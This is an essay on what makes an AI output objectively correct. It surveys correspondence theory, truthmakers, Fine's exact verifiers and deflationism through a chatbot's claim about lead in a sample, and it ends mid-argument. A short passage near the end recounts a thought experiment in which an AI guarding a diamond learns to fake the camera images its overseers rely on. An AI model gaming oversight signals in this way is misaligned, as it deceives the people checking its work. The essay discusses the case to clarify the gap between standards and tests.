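# Objective standards of correctness for AI reasoning and outputs

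## What it means to call an AI output correct

An AI output is correct when it meets a condition that separates right answers from wrong ones. A teacher might compare an answer with a key, a programmer might run the code, a mathematician might feed a proof to a checking program, and a paid rater might pick the better of two replies. In each case, people either judge the output themselves or built the test used to judge it. Philosophers have long argued over whether a claim can be right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it. AI outputs add a complication, since some philosophers doubt that machine-generated text expresses claims at all.

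### Four meanings of "correct"

Suppose a clinician gives a chatbot a laboratory report and asks for one sentence on how much lead a sample contains. The chatbot multiplies the weight of the sample, 10 grams, by the concentration in the report, 0.32 milligrams per gram, and replies: "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." Somebody who calls that reply correct could mean any of four things:

- The claim is true. The sample does contain 3.2 mg of lead.
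- The inference is valid. In every situation where the two figures in the report are right, the total is right too.
- The belief is well supported. Anyone holding the report has good reason to accept the total.
- The response does what the clinician asked. It is one sentence long and gives a quantity of lead for the right sample.

An output can easily be correct in one of these senses and not in another. If the laboratory's instrument has drifted, the claim is false, but the multiplication is still valid, the report is still a good reason to accept the figure, and the clinician still has the one sentence. A chatbot that ignored the report and guessed 3.2 correctly would produce a true claim without justification. *The Twofold Objectivity of Truth* (Sankey, 2023) makes the general point that a belief can be justified and false, or unjustified and true, even if justification is usually a good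 sign of truth.

*Truth predicates, truth bearers, and their variants* (Moltmann, 2018) offers an explanation of why the word "correct" has different uses. A thing is correct when it fulfils the norm that goes with things of its kind, or the norm that matters in the context. A dancer's movements are correct relative to a choreography, a proof relative to a logic, and a sentence relative to a grammar. For claims, beliefs and judgements, the norm is truth, so calling them correct means only that they are true, whether or not anyone had grounds for them. An answer must also respond to its question, so a true remark about Paris is not a correct answer to a question about lead. Requests don't fit this pattern, because people describe a request that someone has carried out as fulfilled rather than correct. A chatbot that writes the limerick a user wanted has fulfilled a request, even if the limerick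 contains no claim that is true or false.

Some philosophers hold that an assertion must be more than true to be correct. Moltmann replies that no such theory can change what the word "correct" conveys in ordinary use. That reply settles only how the word is used. People who rely on AI systems still have good reason to care whether an output is well supported as well as true, because a lucky guess about lead is a bad basis for treating a patient.

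### Standard, test and judge

A standard of correctness is the condition an output has to meet. A test is a procedure for finding out whether the output meets it, and a judge is the person or program that runs the test and reports the result. If an output claims that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, the standard is that the sample does contain 3.2 mg of lead. A chemical assay is a test, and the technician who reads the display is a judge. The instrument can drift and the technician can misread a digit, but neither error changes the amount of lead in the sample.

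The sentence about lead comes from *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026), which uses it to compare ways a claim can arise. A calibrated assay might produce it, backed by logs, reference standards and later checks that can expose a mistake. A language model working from text alone might produce the same words because numbers of that size are typical in that kind of text. The two routes deserve very different amounts of trust, but the sentence is true under exactly the same conditions in both cases.

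Even a very good test of correctness, such as an answer key, can be wrong, so it is not the standard itself. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare what an output conveys with what an idealised person could conclude from reliable written sources, and they count anything outside that benchmark as a hallucination. This benchmark is also a fallible test, because their definitions allow a statement within it to be false when the reliable sources are wrong, and a statement outside it to be true by accident.

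### Two senses of mind-independence

An AI output can be objectively wrong even about a fact that depends on what people think. Madrid is the capital of Spain because Article 5 of the Spanish Constitution gives it that status (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1978), and a constitution has force only while people accept it. But a chatbot that says the capital is Barcelona would be wrong even if every user rated its answer correct.

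The puzzle goes away once we separate two senses of "independent of minds," which *Social Ontology* (Searle, 2006) distinguishes. A thing is independent in the ontological sense if it would exist without anyone's attitudes, as mountains and molecules would but money and presidencies would not. A statement is independent in the epistemic sense if it can be true or false regardless of the attitudes of the people assessing it. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is independent in this sense, while "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is a matter of opinion. A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people collectively accept it as money, but anyone who believes it is not a twenty-dollar bill is mistaken. Likewise, Madrid's status as Spain's capital depends on minds, but a person can still be wrong about it.

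The notion that matters for AI outputs is judgement-independence, which is narrower than either of these. Something is judgement-independent if it holds, or fails to hold, whatever anyone judges or would judge about it. The correctness of the Madrid sentence is judgement-independent so long as no verdict on the sentence makes it correct.

Whether Madrid is the capital of Spain depends on people accepting it as the capital, not on how they grade a chatbot's answer, even if the same people do both. If they all stopped treating Madrid as the capital, it would stop being one, and the sentence would be false because they had changed an institution. Grading the answer doesn't change the institution. If a misprint in a popular quiz book led every Spaniard to mark "Madrid" wrong one evening, while the ministries, the parliament and the constitution carried on as before, Madrid would still be the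 capital and they would all have marked a true answer wrong.

Van Inwagen (2013), in *Philosophy, politics, and objective truth*, explains the underlying idea in terms of what a belief is about. The belief that the earth goes round the sun is made true by the earth and the sun and how they move, and the believer's state of mind contributes nothing. A speaker's state of mind does affect whether statements about their own feelings are true, but only because it is what those statements are about. Sankey is less sure that one account covers both kinds of case and leaves open whether facts about personal taste need a separate one.

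### Content, truth conditions and a two-part formula

Stating the standard exactly requires four terms. A truthbearer is anything that is true or false, such as a sentence, claim, belief or proposition. A proposition is what "Snow is white" and its French translation both express. A truthmaker is the part of reality that makes a truthbearer true. For example, the lead in a sample makes the claim that the sample contains lead true. The content of a sentence, thought or internal state is what it represents as being the case. Its truth condition is how things must be for that content to be true.

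Moltmann argues that "correct" applies to claims and judgements and hardly at all to propositions. English speakers ordinarily say "Mary's claim that the sample is contaminated is correct" but not "the proposition that the sample is contaminated is correct." The claim is also distinct from the act of speaking. Someone can overhear a true claim, which suggests that a claim is a third kind of thing that exists in the world, as acts do, and has a truth value, as propositions are supposed to. The act is correct or incorrect by a separate standard. A clerk ordered to read out a statement acts correctly by reading it, even if the statement is false. Moltmann concludes from such examples that truth is a norm built into claims and beliefs, and that propositions are true only in a derivative way.

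The evidence for this is speakers' sense of what sounds right in a few European languages, and Moltmann calls the idea that all languages follow the pattern speculative. Moltmann attributes a rival reading to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson and rejects it. On that reading, "assertion" can mean either an act or a proposition, so propositions can be correct. The argument matters for AI outputs because, on Moltmann's account, a particular claim belongs to a particular agent. If a chatbot is not an agent, nobody may have claimed anything. But the same account allows for kinds of claim that nobody has ever made, and it makes sense to ask whether such a claim would be correct. A grader can therefore assess the claim that a chatbot's sentence would express if a person asserted it, without deciding whether the chatbot asserts anything.

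Whichever truthbearer one prefers, its truth depends on both language and fact. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, observed that "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" had happened to mean "begat". He warned that it does not follow that every truth divides neatly into a linguistic part and a factual part. The formula below relies only on the observation that truth depends on both.

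Let o be an output. Let C(o) be the set of possible situations in which what o says is so, and let w be the actual situation. Then:

**o is correct exactly when w ∈ C(o)**, that is, when w belongs to C(o).

The idea is standard in the philosophy of language. Sider's teaching handout *Stalnaker on Assertion* describes a proposition as a rule that yields "true" or "false" for each way the world could be. Floridi and colleagues use the same idea for language models. They treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which is true if the actual world is in the set.

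The first step in evaluating the sentence about lead is to fix its content. We have to specify which sample "the sample" refers to and how precise "3.2 mg" is, say anything from 3.15 up to 3.25. The same words said about a different test tube would have a different C(o). The second step is to sort situations by whether the sentence, understood this way, is true in them.

| Possible situation | Lead in the sample | In C(o)? |
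|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 mg | yes |
| B | 2.3 mg | no |
| C | none | no |

The last step is to ask which row is actual. Suppose the true concentration is 0.23 milligrams per gram and someone typed 0.32 into the report. Then w is situation B, which lies outside C(o), so the output is incorrect, even though the chatbot multiplied properly and the clinician had good reason to believe the result. The calculation does not depend on anyone's judgment. A second assay would provide evidence about which row is actual, but would not change it.

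Longer outputs need the formula applied to each claim separately. If one of a summary's forty claims is false, w lies outside C(o) for the summary as a whole, a verdict that is correct but not very informative. Moltmann notes that people handle this by calling a claim partly correct when part of its content is true. An arithmetic statement such as "7 × 8 = 56" is true in every possible situation, so its C(o) contains them all and no measurement bears on it. An instruction such as "Close the window" has no C(o), because it can be carried out but isn't true or false.

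### What a sceptic can deny

A sceptic might deny that C(o) exists. On Floridi and colleagues' account, a model outputs strings of tokens, or word fragments, and the human user assigns propositions to them. If that is right, two users can arrive at different sets, and the output by itself may have none. That would be a serious loss for anyone who wanted the machine's text to have its own standard of correctness, but it would not make correctness a matter of opinion. Once a user has settled on a reading, whether w belongs to the set no longer depends on the user.

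One can also grant that an output has content but deny that w settles whether it is correct. Van Inwagen describes an anti-realist, a composite figure modelled largely on the philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejects the idea that the objects of a belief make it true. For this anti-realist, truth and falsity depend in some important way on what thinking beings do, so no w can settle correctness independently of them. Van Inwagen created the figure to argue against him, and actual anti-realists might not recognise their own views in the description.

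A more cautious sceptic accepts both C(o) and w but denies that anyone can apply the formula, on the grounds that nobody can step outside human thought to compare a sentence with the world as it is in itself. Sankey answers that what truth is and whether anyone can come to know it are separate questions. This is enough to defend the standard, but the clinician still needs some way to tell row A from row B. For that, Sankey appeals to the success of science and the general reliability of common sense. Lead is an easy case because laboratories can repeat a measurement and check it against a sample of known composition. Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no comparable check.

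Four positions on AI outputs answer these doubts differently. The first is that facts make outputs true, so a correct output is correct because of some part of reality, no matter who judges it. Deflationists accept the formula but hold that calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim, so truth has no nature for a theory to explain. A third position is that correctness is what good judgement would accept, so the responses of suitable judges under suitable conditions at least partly determine which outputs are correct. The fourth is that AI outputs mean nothing by themselves and have truth conditions only because people interpret them as meaning something.

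## The view that facts make outputs true

On the first position, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is correct because the sample contains that much lead. The traditional form of this view is the correspondence theory, on which truth is a relation between a truthbearer, such as a sentence or belief, and some portion of reality. It is the closest thing philosophy has to a default view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* reports a 2009 survey of the faculty of 99 leading departments, in which 50.8% accepted the theory or leaned towards it, compared with 24.8% for deflationism and 6.9% for theories that define truth by what people can know or justify.

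### From Aristotle to Russell

Aristotle wrote that a person speaks truly when he says of what is that it is, or of what is not that it is not. This definition mentions neither facts nor correspondence, which is why some deflationists claim him as an ancestor. He comes closer to the correspondence theory elsewhere, when he implies that a man's sitting underlies the statement "He is sitting." Aquinas gave the best-known medieval version, that a judgement is true when it conforms to external reality. Philoponus, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which is found in neither the shoe nor the foot alone.

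Falsehood was harder to explain than truth. Some of Plato's opponents argued that nobody can judge falsely, because to judge falsely is to judge what is not, and what is not isn't there to be judged. Plato answered that a sentence has parts. "Theaetetus sits" names a person and ascribes a state to him, and both the person and the state are real even when he is standing. The same analysis applies to the chatbot. If the sample contains 2.3 mg of lead, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is still about a real sample and a real quantity, but it combines them incorrectly.

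Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore gave the theory its modern form early in the twentieth century. In Russell's version, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. A rival version uses states of affairs, which are ways things might be and which may or may not obtain. A truth corresponds to a state of affairs that obtains, and a falsehood to one that doesn't. This version requires reality to contain such items as snow's being green, but it allows for things that are neither true nor false. A limerick that makes no claim corresponds to no state of affairs, so it is neither. Russell's definition would count the limerick as false unless it were first restricted to truthbearers.

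Neither definition explains what correspondence is. Many theorists have thought of it as shared structure. On this view, the parts of a sentence stand for things, properties and relations, and a true sentence combines its parts in the same way that those things, properties and relations are combined in the fact. J. L. Austin objected that this reads the features of language back into the world. He thought conventions link whole statements to situations, so their parts don't need to match. But no language could have a separate convention for every statement its speakers might make. Readers understand a new sentence from a chatbot because they already know the words and how they combine.

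If correspondence comes from relations between words and things, it is no clearer than those relations. Anyone who doubts that a chatbot's words are about anything will also doubt that they correspond to anything. But this doubt is about meaning in general, and it would count equally against other theories that assume sentences are meaningful.

Structure-matching also seems to require odd facts. To match "The sample contains lead or mercury", a fact would seem to need a part corresponding to "or", and Russell remarked that nobody can look around the world and find an object called "or". His solution, which Wittgenstein shared in outline, was to apply correspondence only to the simplest sentences and use rules to determine whether the rest are true. For example, "p or q" is true if and only if at least one of "p" and "q" is true, and "not p" is true if and only if "p" is false. On this view,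 logical complexity belongs to language, so the world need contain only simple facts.

### What "makes true" means

Truthmaker theory, which took shape in the 1980s, keeps the idea that reality makes claims true but drops the assumption that each truth has its own fact. A single truthmaker can make many claims true. The lead in the sample makes it true that the sample contains lead, that it contains a metal, and that something in the laboratory contains lead. A truth can also have many truthmakers, since any other sample in the laboratory that contains lead would make the last claim true.

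Philosophers usually describe a truthmaker as that in virtue of which something is true. This relation is not causal, since a fact does not act on a sentence the way a potter acts on clay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) traces a series of attempts to replace "in virtue of" with something clearer.

The simplest attempt uses necessity:

**T makes p true when T exists and, necessarily, if T exists then p is true.**

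On one version of this view, a thing makes a statement true if the thing could not exist while the statement was false. This condition looks promising for contingent truths, but it is too weak because it lets anything at all make a necessary truth true. The fact that a sample contains lead could not exist if "the sample contains lead" were false, so the condition correctly counts that fact as making the statement true. But "2 + 2 = 4" is true whatever exists, so the condition also counts the leftovers in a refrigerator as making "2 + 2 = 4" true.

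The logician Greg Restall showed that the problem can extend to ordinary truths. If everything makes every necessary truth true, then an ice floe in the Antarctic makes "Grass is green or grass is not green" true. Plausibly, whatever makes an "or" sentence true does so by making one of its halves true. The ice floe can't make "Grass is not green" true, because that half is false, so it must make "Grass is green" true. The same argument would show that everything makes every truth true.

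One can block the argument by denying that whatever makes an "or" statement true must make one of its halves true. Before a race, perhaps something makes it true that one horse or another will win without making it true of any particular horse. But the refrigerator would still be a truthmaker for arithmetic. David Armstrong, the Australian philosopher who did most to promote truthmakers, treated necessitation as a basic relation between things and truths, but a basic relation can still hold between ice floes and theorems. Barry Smith added a case that involves no necessary truth. If God wills that John kiss Mary, and whatever God wills must happen, then God's willing guarantees that John is kissing Mary, even though the truth of "John is kissing Mary" concerns John and Mary, not God's willing.

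The common fault is that irrelevant things count as truthmakers, and there are two main repairs. One requires a truthmaker to be part of what the truth is about, though "about" is hard to define. The other appeals to grounding, the relation that philosophers express with a non-causal "because", so that T makes p true when p is true because T exists. This excludes a refrigerator as a truthmaker for 2 + 2 = 4, since nobody thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because the refrigerator exists. Some philosophers reply that grounding is no better understood than truthmaking. Jamin Asay adopts neither repair and accepts that ice floes make arithmetic true, because he holds that "truthmaking" is a technical term and that mathematical truths are trivial. Many philosophers of mathematics would dispute that mathematical truths are trivial.

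The grounding account has another drawback when applied to machine text. The marks on a screen could have meant something else, and then the same lead would not have made them true. If truthmakers guarantee truth, they must make true something whose meaning can't vary, such as an abstract proposition. So the lead makes true what the chatbot's sentence means, and makes the words true only given that meaning.

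### No lead, white swans and a theorem

Maximalists hold that every truth needs a truthmaker. Atomists, also called optimalists, require truthmakers only for the simplest truths and explain the rest by the rules of logic. Armstrong, a maximalist, admitted that he had no direct argument for maximalism and proposed instead to test it as a hypothesis. Three outputs that a chatbot might easily produce make good tests.

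On this view, some fact must make the first output, "There is no lead in the sample," true. Russell reluctantly accepted negative facts, which would include the fact that the sample contains no lead. There would have to be a great many of them, since any sample lacks far more things than it contains. It is also hard to see what such a fact would consist of when one of its constituents, the lead, is missing.

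Another proposal is that some positive fact about a water sample rules out its containing lead, as a kingfisher's being blue rules out its being yellow. But a water sample isn't generally in any state that prevents it from containing lead, since containing water is compatible with containing lead. The incompatibility of blue and yellow is also a negative matter, and seems to need its own truthmaker.

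Armstrong's solution was the totality fact. Suppose the sample contains water, sodium and chloride, and nothing else. Then those three substances together stand in a relation to the property of being a substance in the sample, namely that they are all the things that have it. This one fact excludes lead, mercury and everything else. Armstrong thought one totality fact about the whole world could make every negative truth true. Critics reply that "these are all" means "there are no more", so he has replaced many negative facts with one big one. Armstrong accepted that negation was involved, but he had still reduced the number of negative facts.

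C. B. Martin thought absences are localised states of the world, so the lack of lead in a test tube is a condition of that particular tube. This fits how a chemist would talk. He rejected the view that a single cosmic fact makes all claims about absences true, because what makes it true that there is no oil in a car's engine is surely different from what makes it true that there are no dodos. But when people say that a lack of oil ruined an engine, they may only mean that the metal parts ground together and that oil would have prevented this. That explanation doesn't require absences to exist.

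One black swan in Australia is enough to make the output "All swans are white" false and its negation, "Not all swans are white," true. It is harder to say what would have made "All swans are white" true. A list of white swans, however long, doesn't guarantee that all swans are white, because there might be another swan that isn't on it. Adding "and these are all the swans" closes the gap, but that clause is another generalisation, so the maximalist again needs a totality fact.

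The third output is a theorem, say that there are infinitely many primes. Because the theorem is necessarily true, the existence of anything guarantees its truth, even that of an irrelevant object such as an ice floe. A maximalist who wants a relevant truthmaker will probably have to accept numbers, or facts about them, as part of reality. Others say that necessary truths need no truthmaker because they are true whatever exists. This is plausible for "Either it is raining or it isn't," which is true by the rules for "or" and "not" alone. It is less plausible for "Nothing is blue all over and yellow all over," which seems to depend on what the colours are like. Whether arithmetic belongs with the first sentence or the second is an old dispute that truthmaker theory doesn't settle.

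Atomists posit fewer entities. Kevin Mulligan, Peter Simons and Barry Smith proposed that a negative sentence is true simply because the corresponding positive sentence has no truthmaker. There is no lead in the sample, so nothing makes "There is lead in the sample" true, and so its negation is true. Likewise, "All swans are white" would have been true if nothing had made "Some swan is not white" true. John Bigelow generalised the point into the principle that truth depends on being, meaning that a truth could have been false only if something that doesn't exist had existed, or something that does exist had not. David Lewis preferred a looser principle, on which a truth could also have been false if the same things had been arranged differently. He held that a proposition's truth value can't differ unless its subject matter differs.

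Martin complained that this account explains nothing, since saying that "There are no unicorns" is true because nothing exists that would falsify it amounts to saying that it is true because there are no unicorns. Lewis agreed, but replied that saying "There is a cat" is true because there is a cat doesn't explain anything either, and that this is not a flaw.

Mark Jago raises a more awkward objection, which can be adapted to a laboratory example. Suppose a technician knows that there is no lead in the sample. That is a positive truth about the technician, so by the atomist's own rule it needs a truthmaker. Because only truths can be known, this truthmaker must guarantee that the sample contains no lead. If it is a negative fact, the atomist is committed to negative facts after all. If it is something the atomist already accepts, the maximalist can also use it as the truthmaker for "There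 is no lead in the sample." Atomists have tried several answers, and the dispute continues.

The clinician would still have a standard under either outcome. The formula in which o is correct exactly when w ∈ C(o) requires that the actual situation settle whether the output is true, but it doesn't require a separate entity for each truth. Lewis's principle meets this requirement because it implies that no two situations can match in everything in the sample but differ in whether the sample contains lead.

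His principle leaves out the direction of dependence. If truth values can't vary without a change in things, things can't vary without a change in some truth value either. But most people think the sentence is true because there is lead in the tube, and not the other way around. A realist has to add this "because" to the principle, using truthmakers, grounding or an account of how words refer.

### Exact verifiers

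The set C(o) has its own defect, which is that it doesn't distinguish between theorems. Every theorem is true in every possible situation, so "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many primes" have the same C(o). If a student asks a chatbot how many primes there are and it replies "2 + 2 = 4", the reply is true in exactly the same situations as the right answer but doesn't help the student.

Truthmaker semantics, which Kit Fine developed, describes content more finely. It begins with states, which are typically much smaller than whole situations. The sample's containing lead is a state, and so is its raining outside. A state exactly verifies a sentence when it makes the sentence true and is wholly relevant to it, with no idle part. The combined state of lead in the tube and rain outside guarantees that the sample contains lead, but the rain is idle, so the combination isn't an exact verifier.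 Exact falsifiers make a sentence false in the same wholly relevant way. In a simple version, three rules extend the account to complex sentences:

- A state verifies "not A" when it falsifies A, and falsifies "not A" when it verifies A.
- A state verifies "A and B" when it combines a verifier of A with a verifier of B. It falsifies "A and B" when it falsifies either.
- A state verifies "A or B" when it verifies either. It falsifies "A or B" when it combines a falsifier of A with a falsifier of B.

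"The sample contains lead or it doesn't" and "It is raining or it isn't" are both true in every possible situation. By the rules, either the presence or the absence of lead verifies the first, and either rain or dry weather verifies the second. The two sentences share no exact verifier, so they differ in content even though they have the same C(o).

Arithmetic works similarly if the theorist accepts arithmetical states. A state involving 2, 4 and addition verifies "2 + 2 = 4", and states involving primes verify the theorem about primes. The theorist needs impossible states as falsifiers, such as 2 and 2 adding up to 5. The rules derive the difference between the two sentences about lead and rain, but the difference between simple arithmetical sentences comes from the initial choice of states. This limits what the semantics explains, but the semantics still improves on sets of situations,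 which can't record the difference.

The original formula still holds in full. An output is true when at least one of its exact verifiers obtains, and C(o) is the set of situations in which at least one does. A grader can also use the exact verifiers to determine what the output is about, and so whether it answers the question.

Identifying facts by their exact verifiers also helps answer an argument by Donald Davidson that threatens the idea of corresponding facts by concluding that all truths correspond to the same fact. The argument can start with any truth, such as "The sample contains lead." This is logically equivalent to the contrived sentence "The x such that x is Diogenes and the sample contains lead is the x such that x is Diogenes," so perhaps both state the same fact. If "snow is white" replaces "the sample contains lead" inside the description, the description still picks out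 Diogenes, since both are true, so perhaps the fact is still the same. But the new sentence is logically equivalent to "Snow is white." The fact that the sample contains lead would then be the fact that snow is white, and the same steps would apply to any other truth. The argument assumes that logically equivalent sentences state the same fact. Someone who identifies facts by exact verifiers has a principled reason to reject this assumption, because equivalent sentences can have different verifiers. Critics also doubt that one can swap descriptions in this way without changing the fact.

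According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine thinks grounding is a better guide than truthmakers to what reality contains, partly because grounding doesn't assume that the source of every truth is something that exists. This is compatible with using truthmakers to explain meaning, because a theorist can use the state of there being no lead to describe what a sentence means without claiming that absences exist.

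### Facts and minds

Truthmakers alone don't make correctness independent of judgement. An idealist, who thinks that reality is ultimately mental, can agree that every truth has a truthmaker and add that all truthmakers are ideas. Armstrong hoped that the demand for truthmakers would protect the realist's insight that the world exists independently of thought, but the demand doesn't specify what truthmakers are made of. For each kind of output, the realist has to defend the separate premise that the relevant facts don't consist in anyone's judgement of that output. This premise is easy to believe for outputs about lead, which was poisoning people long before anyone could test for it.

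Many philosophers take it for granted that there would be truths even if there were no minds. Scott Soames argues that the proposition that the sun is a star could have been true even if nobody had existed to express it. He also points out that there are more real numbers than sentences, so some truths about numbers have no sentence that expresses them. Ingthorsson, in *Truthmakers Without Truth*, replies that this assumes propositions exist without minds, which the correspondence theory doesn't require. On this view, the sun would still be a star in a world without thinkers, but there would be no propositions about it, and so no truths about it. Ingthorsson recommends the view especially to philosophers who believe that everything real is in space and time, and so can't accommodate eternal propositions.

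His proposal concedes only a little to the sceptic. A claim exists because of minds, but the world still determines whether it is true, just as it does once a user has settled on a reading of a chatbot's words. If only a reader can give words content, then when a program prints a sentence about lead overnight in an empty laboratory, there may be nothing to assess until a technician reads it.

### Can anyone compare a claim with reality?

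The cautious sceptic objects that nobody can step outside human thought to check a sentence against the world. This objection particularly threatens the correspondence theory of truth, because if truth is a match between sentences and the world that nobody can inspect, knowledge seems impossible. Applied to AI, the objection is that a grader who marks an output wrong is only comparing it with the grader's own belief.

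In *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, observes that when people judge someone else's belief to be false, they compare their own picture of that belief with their own picture of the world, rather than comparing the belief with the world directly. The same is true when they judge their own beliefs. This raises the question of why "true" isn't just a way of privileging one's own opinions.

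Yudkowsky replies that beliefs determine what a person predicts, while reality determines what happens. A man convinced that he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but he will still fall. Because predictions and results can differ, we need separate names for what produces each, and Yudkowsky calls them "belief" and "reality". He then describes how reality can correct a belief without anyone leaving their own head. Sunlight bounces off an untied shoelace and enters an eye, where it changes the shape of a molecule in the retina. A nerve signal travels to the brain, which recognises the lace and corrects its earlier belief that the lace was tied.

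In the same essay, written before the era of large language models, Yudkowsky asks whether an AI working alone would need the concept of truth. He imagines a machine that stores the belief that it is daytime and predicts that its sensor will detect blue. Someone ships it to another continent, where it detects the purple-black of night and revises the belief. The machine already represents the fact that changing its memory won't change the sky. It can handle each such case by representing its beliefs and the sky separately, without the word "true". Yudkowsky thinks it would need the general concept only for lessons about all cases, such as that true beliefs tend to produce better predictions than false ones.

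This reply shows that testing does more than compare one opinion with another. When a technician runs an assay for lead, nobody's opinion about the lead controls the signal, and the result can surprise everyone. But a sceptic can point out that the technician's reading of the display is one more experience, and that the account of photons and retinas is itself a set of beliefs. The reply is therefore circular as a proof that a world exists outside the mind. It works better as an explanation of how a belief can come to depend on the facts, assuming such a world exists.

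A more modest reply answers most of the objection. It rejects the assumption that if truth is correspondence, people can know that a belief is true only by knowing that it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the comparison that water is H2O, but people knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, because they could see it and drink it. In the same way, someone can find out that a sample contains lead without comparing a proposition with a fact. Rival theories face the same demand. If truth were coherence with everything a person believes, checking one belief would require surveying all the others, which nobody can do either.

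Yudkowsky also gives a case in which no check is possible. Someone fires a photon into the void between galaxies, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries it so far away that no signal from it could ever return. He thinks it is true that the photon continues to exist and false that it disappears when we lose track of it. The case illustrates how a standard of correctness can apply even where no test is possible. It won't persuade anyone who thinks a claim is true only if good judges could establish it, because it relies on the reader agreeing with him about the photon.

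Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, describe the gap between standards and tests more precisely by distinguishing universal concepts from personal ones. A universal concept can draw on all the information that describes the universe, while a personal concept can draw only on the much smaller part that reaches one agent's senses or sensors. The universal concept of an apple covers all apples and nothing else. A shopper's personal concept covers anything that looks, feels and smells like an apple, including a good enough wax one. How well the two concepts match depends on the surroundings. If wax apples become common in shops, the shopper will make more mistakes despite being as observant as before.

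A thought experiment about a diamond in a vault applies this to machines. An AI guards the diamond, and people check on it through cameras that a thief or the AI could fool. "The cameras show a diamond" belongs with personal concepts, and "The diamond is in the vault" with universal ones. If the people train the AI to keep a diamond visible on the cameras, it may learn to fake the images. Describing that outcome as a failure takes both concepts, because nothing looks wrong if the images are the only test.

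An obvious objection is that a concept defined over all of U is useless, because nobody has access to U. People often judge methods without any truth to check them against. Judges at an ethics competition mark the quality of an argument without an answer key, and people have views about sensible ways to forecast human society 10,000 years from now, though they will never be able to check the forecasts. On this view, it might be better to study how people make such judgements than to posit a standard they can't consult.

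Nobody has to consult the universal concept to judge a method. People compare the method with their own model of the world and hope that the model is good enough. The universal concept defines what they are hoping for. For the long forecast, it also identifies two ways this hope can fail. The world in which people learned to forecast may be too unlike the distant future, or their sense of a good method may be a poor guide to which methods would succeed even in the world they know. Both are failures to match the facts, and either can occur without affecting anyone's opinion of the method.

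The protest is therefore right about evidence, since a grader can't use the universal concept to decide which forecast to trust. But it is wrong about definition, because without something like that concept, a grader whose opinions all agreed with one another could not even wonder whether those opinions were mistaken. The argument is weaker for the ethics competition because it assumes that the judges' question has a correct answer.

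## The view that truth needs no theory

A grader who has marked "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" as correct can still wonder whether she was right. Her question seems to be about the lead, and to make sense without any account of facts or of how words correspond to them. Deflationists, who hold that calling a claim "true" adds nothing to it, accept both points. If they are right, outputs can have an objective standard of correctness without truthmakers (things in the world that make claims true).

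### The schema and three outputs

An early statement of the view comes from Ramsey (1927), in *Facts and Propositions*, where he held that anyone who calls it true that Caesar was murdered is saying only that Caesar was murdered. Quine, who distrusted talk of propositions, made a similar point about sentences. Quotation marks turn "snow is white" into the name of a sentence, and adding "is true" cancels the quotation marks. Someone who calls the sentence true is therefore calling snow white, and Quine described truth as a device of disquotation. The idea fits into one line, the T-schema, which takes its letter from the logician Alfred Tarski's work on defining truth:

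**"p" is true if and only if p.**

Putting the same declarative sentence in both places gives an instance of the schema. Here are the instances for three outputs that a chatbot might produce:

- "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is true if and only if the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead.
- "There are infinitely many primes" is true if and only if there are infinitely many primes.
- "Lying is wrong" is true if and only if lying is wrong.

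A correspondence theorist can accept all three, and Tarski allowed that more could be said about truth. But deflationists claim that such instances leave out nothing important. Horwich's *Truth* (1998) defends a version called minimalism, on which the complete theory of truth is an endless list of instances, stated for propositions rather than sentences.

The conditions on the right-hand sides have little in common. A chemist can investigate the first, a mathematician can prove the second, and people argue about the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) gives two more examples. Political history explains why it is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, physics explains why it is true that the earth revolves around the sun, and no further explanation covers both. On this view, being true is more like being a game than being a mammal. Mammals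 share a line of descent, but nothing comparable explains why chess and catch are both games.

Some puzzles about truthmakers disappear on this view. "There is no lead in the sample" is true if and only if there is no lead in the sample, and a deflationist can say so without positing a negative fact. Other puzzles remain but are no longer about truth. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes seems to imply that numbers exist, and a deflationist who accepts the theorem still has to decide how to treat that apparent implication.

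### What the word is for

Even if "true" adds nothing to a claim, the word lets people endorse claims they can't state. Suppose a model writes a long report on contaminated wells, and an auditor who trusts the model but hasn't read the report says, "Everything in the model's report is true." She can't drop "true" and assert the claims themselves, because she doesn't know what they are. Without the word, she would have to say that if the report claims that well 1 contains lead, then well 1 contains lead, and do the same for every other claim a report could contain. "True" lets her say all this in one sentence. A colleague who accepts her remark and then reads "Well 7 contains lead" in the report can conclude that well 7 contains lead. Horwich thinks the word exists only to meet this kind of logical need.

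Deflationists use the same device to answer two objections. Crispin Wright argued that truth is a norm, and so must be more than a logical convenience, because people can criticise an untrue assertion even when the speaker had good evidence for it. Deflationists reply that the norm can be stated for any single assertion without the word "true". For example, it is a fault to assert that the sample contains lead when it doesn't. The word is needed only to state the norm for every possible assertion at once.

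The other objection is that true beliefs help people get what they want, so truth seems to explain success. A clinician who correctly believes that a patient has lead poisoning will probably choose a treatment that works. But the explanation can cite the lead poisoning rather than the truth of the belief, and the general claim about true beliefs collects many such explanations. Critics point out that "Metals conduct electricity" is also a generalisation, and nobody infers that being metal explains nothing. The deflationist has to show that the generalisation about true beliefs is different because it summarises separate connections rather than stating a law. That dispute remains open, but both sides accept the instances of the schema, and a grader needs only those to state when an output is correct.

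### Realism about lead

It might seem that if truth has no nature, nothing can be objectively correct. Horwich thinks this confuses two claims, that truth is not a substantial property and that nothing is true. A deflationist can argue for the objectivity of the output about lead as follows:

1. Whether the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead does not depend on anyone's judgement of the output.
2. The claim that the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead is true if and only if the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead.
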